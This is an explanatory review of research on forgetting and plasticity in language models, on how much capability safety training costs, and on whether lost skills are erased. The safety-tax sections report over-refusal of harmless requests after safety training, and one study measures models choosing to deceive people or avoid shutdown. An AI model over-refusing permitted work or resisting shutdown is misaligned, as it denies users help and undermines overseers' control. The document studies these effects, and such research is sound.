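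Part of the explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more fragile. In models with 15 million to 90 million parameters, adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more damage the longer pretraining had lasted. Springer and colleagues explain this with a simple linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. If feature n has strength σ_n, learning it changes the noisy network's loss by about

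$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma_n)\,\sigma_n,$$

where d is the number of inputs and γ is the size of the noise. Learning the feature reduces the loss by σ_n², but noise in the weights that represent it adds 2dγ²σ_n. With 100 inputs and noise of 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 0.8 then lowers the loss by 0.24, but learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. Without noise, both would have improved the network.

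Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the fragility comes from lowering the learning rate during pretraining, rather than from the number of tokens alone. If the loss has curvature h, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate. The distance grows when ηh exceeds 2, so a high learning rate keeps the network out of sharply curved regions. A lower rate lets the network enter these regions, where the same fine-tuning update does more damage.

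SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B were trained at a constant learning rate for much of pretraining. Their sharpness (a measure of this curvature) stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning also jumped at that point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this timing does not prove causation. A falling learning rate cannot explain the results with Vietnamese, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues kept the rate constant after a short warm-up.

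Researchers disagree about whether overtraining is a loss of plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat it as one, while Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as more plastic because they learn new features and lose old ones more readily. The OLMo-1B results partly support both views. The longer-trained model got worse at following instructions, which fine-tuning was meant to teach. When the researchers instead fine-tuned it to work with images, its score on that task kept improving with more pretraining, but it forgot more of its other skills.

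The model with the lowest pretraining loss is not always the best starting point for further training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The usual setting is 0.1. For a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a setting of 0.6 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 1.0 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. With 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss and 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning.

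### When fine-tuning leaves less for RL to improve

Too much supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also reduce what a model gains from later RL. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a four-billion-parameter model after 2 and 32 training passes through a set of mathematics examples. The extra passes raised its accuracy on MATH-500 only from 15.2% to 15.8%. RL then improved the 32-pass model much less than the 2-pass model, both on tasks like those in training and on unfamiliar ones.

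The researchers call this a loss of plasticity, but a lack of variety in the model's answers may explain some of it. The extra SFT reduced the model's entropy from 0.184 to 0.024, and RL can reward only the answers a model produces. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* warns that an RL system may fail because it does not explore enough, rather than because its network cannot learn. Training both versions on the same new set of example answers would help separate these explanations, since neither would have to find the answers itself.

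*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) describes a different limit on learning during RL with verifiable rewards. It uses "primacy bias" to mean that a model keeps relying on features it learned before RL began. These features changed little, and the models improved mainly on easy problems. Learning hard problems could help a model solve a wider range of problems, but it also made the model forget some easy ones.

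Xi and colleagues trained language-model agents in one environment and then another. Most scored only slightly lower in the second environment than agents trained only there, so they showed at most a small loss of plasticity. But two environments may be too few to reveal the problem, because Dohare and colleagues note that plasticity loss may not appear over a small number of tasks.

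## How much capability does safety training cost?

Safety training has lowered language models' scores on reasoning tests by anywhere from zero to about 40 percentage points, and the drop can vary almost that much even with the same safety examples. The largest drops come from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that changes every weight in the model. Researchers have reduced them to a few points or less with gentler training, or with examples in the model's own words. In this section, "alignment" has its more usual meaning of agreement with human intentions and values.

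### What counts as a safety tax

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the safety tax as a fall in a model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks. If Δ is the change in that score from before safety training to after it, then

$$\text{tax}=\max(0,-\Delta).$$

The tax is the drop in a model's score after safety training, so a fall from 65.5 to 64.8 is a tax of 0.7 points, and a model whose score rises has no tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning "inevitably" causes, which assumes a loss before one is measured.

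A user may fail to get a good answer because the model can no longer solve the problem, but also for reasons other than inability. The model may refuse a harmless request, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, because it resembles a harmful one. Researchers call this over-refusal and measure it with sets of harmless questions that sound alarming, such as XSTest. A separate filter may also block the request or the answer, but this leaves the model's weights, and so its ability, unchanged.

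### The first measurements

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) credit Askell and colleagues (2021) with the first study of the alignment tax. In 2022, OpenAI trained GPT-3 with human feedback to produce InstructGPT, which did worse than GPT-3 on some public benchmarks. OpenAI reduced these losses by mixing updates on the pretraining text into the reinforcement learning (RL). That year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that small models lost ability after training with human feedback, while large ones gained.

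The 2025 survey also describes a later study by Lin and colleagues, who found losses in translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. Merging models worked best of the remedies they tried. These early projects trained models to be helpful as well as safe, so their results do not show how much of the loss came from learning to refuse.

### Refusal training in reasoning models

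Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, have shown some of the largest capability losses from safety training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied s1.1-32B, LIMO-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, three 32-billion-parameter models that other developers had made by training the same Qwen model to reason. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of each model with five passes through 1,000 safety examples.

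The researchers compared two data sets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of thinking and an immediate refusal. SafeChain contains long reasoning about the request, written by a version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers then asked each model 1,000 harmful questions from the BeaverTails collection, and another model judged whether the answers were harmful. The table gives the results for s1.1-32B in percent.

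| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original Qwen model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Or SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered reasoning accuracy by 30.9 points, to below that of the original Qwen model. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7.1 points. The SafeChain model still reasoned much better than the original, but it gave nearly twice as many harmful answers.

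The researchers tested the other two models only on GPQA. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of harmful answers.

| Model | Before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6 / 50.7 | 40.4 / 6.3 | 54.6 / 42.1 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 1.2 | 41.4 / 30.5 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when developers train for one and then the other. The LIMO result does not fit a simple trade-off, because SafeChain lowered LIMO's accuracy by 8.1 points without making the model any safer.

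### Rewriting the safety examples

Xie and colleagues suspected that models lose reasoning ability in safety training because the examples come from people or other models and do not resemble the model's own writing. In their method, distribution-grounded refinement, the model rephrases each example's reasoning and refusal in its own words before it is trained on them. They keep the original if the new version is longer than 5,000 tokens or contains comments about the rewriting task.

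They tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, with DirectRefusal and two other data sets, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. STAR-1 contains reasoning based on written safety policies, and R1-ACT trains the model to assess whether a request is harmful before answering. Before safety training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe responses to 38.3% of the prompts in three safety tests.

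| Safety data | Reasoning, original examples | Reasoning, rewritten examples | Safe responses, original | Safe responses, rewritten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered 30.2 of the 39.3 points lost with DirectRefusal, but all three models trained on rewritten examples still scored 9 to 16 points below s1.1-7B. With the 32-billion-parameter model, DirectRefusal lowered the average from 68.4% to 47.0%, and the rewritten version lowered it to 60.1%.

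### How much of the loss is inability?

Some of the low scores probably occur because the model fails to give usable answers. MMLU-Pro, one of the four reasoning tests, offers up to ten options per question, so random guessing would score about 10%. After training on the original R1-ACT examples, the model scored 4.3%. Forgetting the subject matter would not normally push a score below the level of guessing, but replies without a readable choice would.

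The 5,000-token limit on replies may also have lowered some scores by cutting off long answers from s1.1-7B, the reasoning model. Even before safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 57.4% for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model.

Misplaced refusals probably also explain part of the measured loss in capability. Before safety training, s1.1-7B answered every harmless question in the XSTest comparison. After training on DirectRefusal, it answered only 49.8%, and its refusals often used stock phrases from the training examples. Xie and colleagues think these phrases also help explain why the model's answers to mathematics problems had so little wording in common with its answers before the training.

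Models can learn to refuse too often from very little data. After a model was trained on only ten DirectRefusal examples, its share of safe responses rose from 38.3% to 89.3%, but it answered 51.8% of the harmless XSTest questions. Xie and colleagues suggest that the examples activate knowledge the model already has. Ten examples are unlikely to have taught it what makes a request dangerous.

### Letting the model write its own refusals

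In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) have the model create its own safety training examples. For harmful prompts, they add an instruction saying that the prompt is harmful and the model should refuse. The model answers harmless prompts normally. A separate safety classifier removes unsafe answers, and the model trains on the rest without the added instruction.

The instruction matters because a model that usually complies produces few refusals to learn from. In a comparison without the instruction, Lee and colleagues kept a prompt only if all five sampled answers were safe. A prompt the model handles safely half the time would pass this test about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), while one it handles safely 95% of the time would pass about 77% of the time. The training set would therefore consist mostly of prompts the model already tends to handle safely. This version did not improve the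 safety of the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

For harmless prompts, the filtering can change the quality of the training answers only slightly. Let α be the share of answers that the classifier accepts, and let S be the average score of the accepted answers, the rejected answers or all of them, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

$$S_{\text{accepted}}-S_{\text{all}}=(1-\alpha)(S_{\text{accepted}}-S_{\text{rejected}}),$$

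so the difference cannot exceed 1 − α. If the classifier accepts 98% of the answers, filtering changes their average score by at most 2 points. This limit applies to the training answers, not to the trained model, which may imitate them imperfectly.

The ThinkSafe paper compares its method with existing data sets on seven models. The table shows the change in average reasoning accuracy, in points. The last column gives a combined safety score before and after ThinkSafe. The score averages the share of harmful answers on three tests and the share of refusals on XSTest, so lower is better.

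| Model | Accuracy before | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe | Safety score with ThinkSafe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.0 | −4.3 | −5.1 | −3.3 | −1.0 | 48.2 → 29.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.9 | −0.9 | −3.9 | +0.2 | −0.5 | 35.3 → 17.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 | +0.2 | +2.7 | 22.6 → 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.1 | +1.9 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +2.3 | 19.6 → 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 53.8 | −0.9 | −0.2 | −1.6 | +3.5 | 50.2 → 42.2 |
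| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 69.2 | −1.5 | +0.1 | −1.0 | +0.4 | 43.7 → 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 67.7 | −4.7 | −3.6 | −3.2 | −0.1 | 39.1 → 19.1 |

ThinkSafe made every model safer and never lowered reasoning accuracy by more than 1 point. Training on the other data sets also lowered accuracy far less than in the earlier experiments. Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

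### Does unfamiliar data explain the tax?

Xie's and Lee's groups share the explanation that safety examples do more damage when they differ more from what the model would have written itself. This fits the finding that forgetting grows with the KL divergence between a trained model and its base. It also fits one result from Huang and colleagues, who found that training on SafeChain, which came from a DeepSeek model, lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by only 1.0 point but lowered the other two models' scores by 7.1 and 8.1.

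The most direct support comes from Lee and colleagues, who had Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B each write safety examples and then trained each model on the other's. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy, compared with 0.5 when it trained on its own examples. The DeepSeek model also lost accuracy when it trained on examples from Qwen3, the stronger reasoner, so Qwen3's loss may not be simply because it copied a weaker model's style.

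Other results are harder to square with this explanation. Lee and colleagues used perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, to measure how predictable each data set was to the model before training. For Qwen3-1.7B, ThinkSafe's examples had a perplexity of 1.55 and STAR-1's had 7.35. Yet training on STAR-1 left the model's accuracy essentially unchanged. With Qwen3-8B, training on any of the data sets from outside the model raised accuracy.

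Xie and colleagues also report that reasoning accuracy fell as the trained model's answers became less similar to the original model's. But they measured similarity on mathematics problems, and a model that starts getting those problems wrong will write different answers, so the correlation does not show that unfamiliar training examples caused the errors. Their results also vary between runs. Training on 600 of the original examples gave an accuracy of 16.4% in one experiment and 29.0% in what appears to be the same condition in another.

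The effect on capability also depends on whether the training examples include reasoning. Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from ThinkSafe's refusals but kept it in the answers to harmless prompts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B's reasoning accuracy fell from 67.6% to 64.1%, and its safety score worsened from 19.1 to 33.7. They suggest that switching between thinking and not thinking may have disrupted the model's reasoning habits. This could help explain the large losses with DirectRefusal, which always uses short, fixed thinking.

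### Protecting reasoning during RL

Sun and colleagues train for safety with RL and include mathematics, programming and general questions in the same updates. Their method, SAVeR², rewards the model for assessing whether a request is harmful, avoiding harmful content, giving an answer consistent with its reasoning, and offering safe advice when it refuses.

It also changes any safety update that would directly undo progress in reasoning. Let g_s and g_r be the gradients of the safety and reasoning losses. If their product is negative, a step that improves safety makes reasoning worse. SAVeR² then replaces the safety gradient with

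$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{g_s\cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r.$$

Suppose the safety gradient g_s is (3, −2) and the reasoning gradient g_r is (0, 1). Their dot product is −2, so the corrected safety gradient is (3, −2) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 0). The correction removes the part that would have harmed reasoning and leaves the rest of the safety update unchanged. This protection is exact only for very small steps and covers only the kinds of reasoning task in the training data.

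Sun and colleagues tested SAVeR² on three DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models. The general average covers mathematics, programming and knowledge. Higher scores are better for both the general average and safety.

| Model | General average, before → after | Safety average, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.5B | 45.9 → 47.4 | 31.0 → 82.7 |
| 7B | 65.5 → 64.8 | 44.0 → 92.8 |
| 14B | 73.4 → 73.8 | 60.8 → 94.3 |

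The paper gives 65.8 as the largest model's starting safety average, but the individual scores average 60.8.

By the researchers' definition, only the 7B model had a tax, a drop of 0.7 points in its general average. Its programming score on LiveCodeBench fell further, from 39.8% to 33.7%. The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests, which the general average does not measure. Its refusal rate on three sets of such requests rose from 4.7% before safety training to 47.7% after it. Adding harmless requests to the training reduced the rate to 22.3%, still almost five times the original.

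RL with a simpler reward also reduced general capability relatively little. Sun and colleagues trained the same models with GRPO and PPO, using a single reward for safe responses. The general average fell by 0.9 to 3.8 points, less than with SFT on STAR-1 at every size. However, the largest model lost 9.0 points with Alpha-Align, another RL method.

The researchers also applied SAVeR² to the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its score on MMLU fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. On a test of whether its reasoning correctly identified the risk in a request, its score rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. MMLU relies heavily on knowledge, so a small change there is weak evidence about long mathematical reasoning. Huang and colleagues quote a passage from DeepSeek's report on R1 that describes a late stage of RL intended to improve helpfulness and harmlessness while also refining reasoning. The passage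 does not include a measurement of any loss of capability.

### Adding examples of good behaviour to pretraining

Developers can also try to make a model safer before it learns to follow instructions. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, adding synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations to make up about 1% of the training text.

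The models then chose between two actions that an AI assistant might take. Before instruction tuning, the documents reduced the rate of misaligned choices, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown, from 45% to 9%. After both models received the same instruction and preference training and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was 9% with the documents and 34% without them.

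Average performance on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45% when the documents appeared throughout pretraining, and to 47% when the researchers added them only near the end. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax, but the losses were uneven. With documents throughout, scores fell by 11 points on both ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, and PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The score for following instructions did not change.

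Each pretraining run took about 20,000 GPU hours, so the researchers could not repeat the runs with different random seeds. Some of the 2-to-4-point difference may therefore be ordinary variation between models.

### Would harmless training data do the same damage?

Almost any fine-tuning can reduce a model's ability, so a lower score after safety training does not show that the safety content caused the drop. A fair test would train a second copy of the model on the same number of harmless examples, with similar lengths, the same outside source and the same training settings. If, for example, safety data lowered the score by 31 points and harmless data lowered it by 25, only the 6-point difference would be specific to safety.

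Huang and colleagues compare two kinds of safety data but do not include a model trained only on harmless examples. Xie and colleagues likewise compare safety data sets with rewritten versions of the same data. Tice and colleagues trained another model with an equal amount of synthetic text about badly behaved AI systems, which could have served as a comparison, but they leave that model out of their main table of capability results.

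Chen and colleagues measured a 38.5-point loss after harmless SFT on MMLU, so a 31-point fall after safety training is within the range that fine-tuning can cause without any safety data.

The rewriting experiment is a partial control because it uses the same harmful prompts and produces almost the same level of safety. Rewriting recovered about three-quarters of the points lost with DirectRefusal, so the model could have learned to refuse without most of that loss.

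The training method also has a large effect. DirectRefusal lowered s1.1-7B's reasoning accuracy by 39.3 points when Xie and colleagues trained every weight, but it never lowered a model's accuracy by more than 4.7 points in the LoRA experiments by Lee and colleagues. Some of those models learned little from it; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, for instance, became no safer overall. But Qwen3-1.7B's rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a safety test, fell from 36.1% to 5.8%, while its reasoning accuracy fell by only 0.9 points.

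Xie and colleagues also tried a form of LoRA with a lower learning rate on s1.1-7B. After training on the rewritten DirectRefusal examples, the model gave safe responses 98.7% of the time and averaged 59.2% on the reasoning tests, slightly above its original 57.8%, so it showed no safety tax. The comparison with the original examples is less informative because the model trained on them scored exactly the same on all three safety tests as it had before training. Either the training had no effect on those scores or the table contains an error.

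Estimates can differ even when the model, data set and main training settings are the same. After DirectRefusal training, s1.1-32B scored 48.8% on MATH500 in Huang and colleagues' tests and 74.4% in Xie and colleagues' tests. Before this training, the two groups' scores were within 1 point of each other. A single published figure is therefore weak evidence of how much capability safety training removes, even for one model.

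### When reasoning training weakens safety

Training a model to reason can also undo earlier safety training. Huang and colleagues found that all three reasoning models they tested gave harmful answers more often than the Qwen model they came from, two of them more than three times as often. Training these models to solve problems evidently did not preserve their tendency to refuse harmful requests.

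In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), Latif, Dailey and colleagues tested whether reasoning itself makes answers less safe. They compared Qwen3 models' answers with and without written thinking, keeping the weights the same. The table shows the share of final answers that another model judged unsafe.

| Qwen3 size | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.6B | 47.1 | 52.8 |
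| 1.7B | 31.7 | 40.8 |
| 4B | 16.4 | 18.9 |
| 8B | 18.3 | 20.0 |

The unsafe rate rose with thinking at every model size, although the increase in the largest model was not statistically significant. A loss of safety skills cannot explain these differences, because the weights are the same with and without thinking. The models sometimes refuse without thinking and comply after thinking. Latif and colleagues suggest a tension between completing a task and refusing it, but do not identify the mechanism.

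They also compared two versions of OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its training stages. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the unsafe rate was 39.0% for the base model, 3.9% for the final version trained for ordinary instructions, and 7.6% for the one trained to think at length. The two trained versions also learned from different data, so reasoning training may not account for the gap between them.

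A model can regain safety with little loss of reasoning ability. At each training step, Latif and colleagues made 30 slightly altered copies of VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, and scored them for refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. They then moved the model's weights towards those of the better copies, while also pulling the weights back towards their starting values. The unsafe rate fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, while accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 93.0% to 92.5%, a difference of one problem.

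The same pull towards the starting weights also seems to have helped with safety. Without it, the unsafe rate fell only to 13.8%, and mathematics accuracy was 91.5%. These results come from one training run per method, and the same language model judged the answers in both training and testing. No separate test measured over-refusal, so the models may have become more likely to refuse harmless requests.

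## Is a lost skill erased or only out of reach?

Fine-tuned language models still store much of what they appear to forget, and a different prompt, brief retraining or a small change to the weights can bring it back. The strongest evidence of erasure concerns individual facts, which fade slowly as a model learns new ones. The evidence is less clear for complex skills, such as solving mathematics problems or answering questions with a search engine, because the methods that seem to restore these skills may be teaching them again.

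### Four tests and their limits

A low score alone cannot show whether a skill is gone, so researchers change the test conditions or the model and test it again.

| Test | If the skill returns | If it does not return |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the prompt or add worked examples | The model probably still had the skill, unless the prompt taught it or gave away the answer | A different prompt might still work |
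| Sample many answers | The model can still reach the answer, unless it was a lucky guess | The right answer may just be very rare |
| Retrain briefly on a few examples | The model probably still had the skill if it learns much faster than a model that never had it | The skill may be gone, or the examples may have been unsuitable |
| Restore part of the old weights | The remaining weights still support the skill | Changes elsewhere may have hidden or erased it |

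A retraining test needs a comparison model because some skills are easy to learn from scratch. Suppose a fine-tuned model returns to 80% accuracy after training on 50 examples. If a similar model that never had the skill reaches 75% with the same examples, the fast recovery is weak evidence that the fine-tuned model retained any of the skill. The evidence is much stronger if the second model reaches only 10%.

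Restoring all the old weights would always bring the skill back, so it can't show whether the skill was erased or only out of reach. The test is more informative when researchers undo only a small part of the change, and when undoing a random change of the same size has no effect.

None of these tests can prove that a skill is gone. The case for erasure grows stronger as more of them fail.

### Mistaking one task for another

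A model may lose the use of a skill because it infers the wrong task from a prompt. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed an explanation of this kind in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as showing that a different prompt can restore lost abilities.

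This could explain why the Llama model that Chen and colleagues trained on number puzzles did so badly at conversation. If so, a prompt that looks less like the fine-tuning data should recover more of the old ability. The explanation is harder to apply when the old and new tasks look alike, as when both consist of questions about people.

### Forgetting facts about imaginary people

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment in which they knew exactly which facts a model had learned. They invented 200,000 people and gave each one six attributes, including a birthday, a university and an employer. An untrained model first learned statements about 100,000 of these people. In Task 0, it learned to answer questions about the same people, without being given any new facts. In Task 1, it learned to answer questions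 about 20,000 people it had not seen before.

Accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 training steps of Task 1, and later rose only to about 20%. To test whether the facts had survived, the researchers retrained copies of the model on half of the Task 0 data and tested them on the other half. The retraining data did not contain the test answers, so a model that lacked those facts would have scored close to zero. Copies taken during the first 150 steps of Task 1 recovered to nearly 100%, and a copy taken at the end recovered to 96%. These recovery scores were based on the whole answer being correct, while the earlier accuracy figures were based on only the first token.

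Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply stored knowledge to a particular task. The first 150 steps of Task 1 changed the weights in much the same directions as Task 0 had, which suggests that those steps undid what the model had learned about answering the questions. Later steps changed the weights in different directions.

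The same researchers also tested safety training, but the result is harder to interpret. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that changed how it described its own role lowered its safety score from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals then raised the score to about 99%. A model that had never had safety training might also learn to refuse from ten examples, so the speed of recovery does not by itself show that the original training survived. The score also measured only responses to harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have done just as well.

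### How new answers can hide old ones

Palit and colleagues used similar invented biographies to find out what makes stored facts inaccessible. They randomly split the possible answers for each attribute, such as home town, into two halves. People in set A had answers from the first half, and people in set B had answers from the second. After a small network had learned both sets, the researchers trained it only on new people whose answers came from B's half.

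Recall of set A collapsed well before the network had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered, even though no facts from set A appeared in training again. After that, it slowly declined. Recall of set B remained mostly intact.

The collapse came from a change that affected all the facts in set A in the same way. In an invented example, the network scores each town that a person in set A might come from. Boston, the correct answer, scores 5, another town in A's half scores 2, and a town in B's half scores 3. Because all the new people come from towns in B's half, early training adds 4 to the score of every town there. The town in B's half now scores 7 and beats Boston, although Boston still beats the other town in its own half. Subtracting the 4 points would make Boston win again.

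The researchers did this subtraction in the trained network. If z_a(t) is the set of scores for old fact a after t training steps, then

$$z_a(t)-z_a(0)=c(t)+v_a(t),$$

where c(t) is the average change for all the facts in set A about the same attribute, and v_a(t) is the rest of the change for that particular fact. Subtracting c(t) removed the collapse entirely. Only the slow decline remained.

The network partly reversed the shared change by itself because normalisation keeps the overall size of its internal activity fixed. Suppose the activity for a fact has a shared part of size s and a part specific to that fact of size σ, at right angles to each other. After normalisation, the specific part has a relative size of

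$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}.$$

If σ is 1, this falls from 1 to about 0.32 as s grows from 0 to 3. At first, shrinking the specific parts helps the network learn the new facts, because those parts still point to wrong answers. Once they point to the right answers, a large shared part hinders learning, so training reduces it, which also makes the old facts accessible again.

Next, the researchers tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on ordinary text. They trained it further on either invented people with randomly assigned details or real products and their manufacturers. In both cases, its recall of facts it had known before dropped, but recall recovered without further help only when the model was trained on the invented people. The researchers suggest that recall didn't recover with the products because a product's type hints at its manufacturer, as a car model hints at a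 carmaker, so the shared change remained useful and training never reversed it.

They then removed the strongest single direction from the change to each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, so it may simply have undone some of the training. However, once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had when it knew the new facts equally well. Most of the old facts had therefore survived, although this result comes from only one pretrained model.

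### Repairing a model from outside

*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restores general abilities by attaching a small network to a frozen fine-tuned model. The network, which has only about 0.13% as many parameters as the model, takes the model's internal activity as input and adds a correction just before the model predicts the next token. A gate applies the correction to general questions and reduces it for the fine-tuning task.

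The researchers first train such repairs for several fine-tuned models. They then train another network to generate a repair for a new model, which needs no further training. The network's input is the change that fine-tuning made to that model's internal activity on 150 general prompts.

In the main test, they repaired versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for three tasks: classifying contract clauses, identifying requests to a voice assistant, and answering questions about a passage. Fine-tuning had reduced the models' average score on 15 general benchmarks to about 82% of the base models' average. Repair raised it to 93.4%, recovering about 62% of the loss, and the models kept 99.5% of their average performance on the specialised tasks.

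The results vary widely between tests:

| Model and fine-tuning task | Test | Base | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen, voice assistant | MATH | 39.3 | 0.0 | 35.8 |
| Qwen, questions about a passage | ARC-Challenge (school science) | 51.4 | 59.9 | 70.4 |
| Llama, contract clauses | MMLU (academic subjects) | 64.0 | 28.1 | 28.4 |

The recovery on MATH suggests that Qwen still had much of its mathematical ability. The added network has fewer than 10 million parameters, so it is unlikely to have learned to solve the problems on its own. But on ARC-Challenge, the repaired model scored 19 points above the base model. The added network must have supplied something new there, and it had learned from labelled training examples for the same 15 benchmarks.

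Training the same kind of network for the base model, which has lost nothing, would show how much the repair can teach. The researchers did test a single shared repair on all three Qwen models, and it raised their average score by about 4.9 points, compared with 7.2 for repairs generated separately for each model. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on what a particular model had lost. The shared repair may have taught general test-taking skills, or fine-tuning may have hidden abilities in similar ways in all three models.

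Llama's MMLU score hardly recovered and remained close to the 25% expected from guessing. The knowledge was still intact in the original weights, because the researchers had fine-tuned the model with LoRA, and switching off the added weights would restore the base model. With those weights on, the model could use little of that knowledge, even after the repair.

### Problems an agent used to solve

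An agent can also stop solving particular problems during a single training run even as its overall score rises, which researchers call temporal forgetting. In *Agentic-OPD*, Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied this by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO separately in five domains: answering questions with a search engine, using a Python interpreter, shopping online, doing simulated science tasks and carrying out household instructions. They saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, during each run.

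In one search experiment, researchers saved 100 checkpoints over 500 training steps and tested them all on the same held-out questions. Of these questions, 4,553 were each answered correctly by at least three checkpoints, but the final checkpoint answered only 2,808 correctly. It therefore failed at least 1,745 of the 4,553, or 38%.

That does not mean the agent forgot 38% of what it had learned. Suppose each checkpoint has an independent 5% chance of answering a question correctly, and this chance stays the same throughout training. The chance that at least three of the 100 checkpoints answer it correctly is about 88%, but the final checkpoint will fail 95% of the time. Such a question would usually count as forgotten even though the agent had never reliably known the answer. The same effect makes pass@100 higher than pass@1.

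Bian and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so random sampling did not cause the differences. But small changes to the weights can still flip a borderline answer between wrong and right. The researchers do not report how many flips they would expect by chance, so it is unclear how much of the 38% represents forgetting. Better evidence would be a large number of questions that the agent answered correctly at many consecutive checkpoints and then consistently failed.

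The researchers then used the older checkpoints to teach the one with the best validation score. At each stage, they chose as teacher the checkpoint that solved the most problems the student was failing, giving extra weight to problems that earlier teachers had not covered. They found training problems on which this teacher did better than the student, then trained the student on its own failed attempts, moving its token probabilities towards the teacher's. Average accuracy on seven question-answering tests rose by 2.6 to 7.4 points across three models. In the other four domains, average scores rose by 2.5 to 6.0 points.

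These gains show that older checkpoints can be useful teachers, but not that the student still had the lost skills, because the teachers could have supplied them. On 2,000 validation questions, a Qwen3-4B student regained 60 correct answers but lost 45 others, raising its accuracy from 55.25% to 56.0%. If each of the 105 changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a difference at least this large would occur about 17% of the time. The gain may also be larger than it would be on new questions, because the researchers used these questions to choose the teachers and the best version of the student.

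### Where the evidence of erasure is strongest

The clearest signs of erasure come from the slow decline that remained after Palit and colleagues removed the shared change in their experiments. Training on each new fact also slightly altered how the network represented individual old facts. These alterations differed between old facts, so no single correction could undo them. They kept building up even while recall of set A was recovering.

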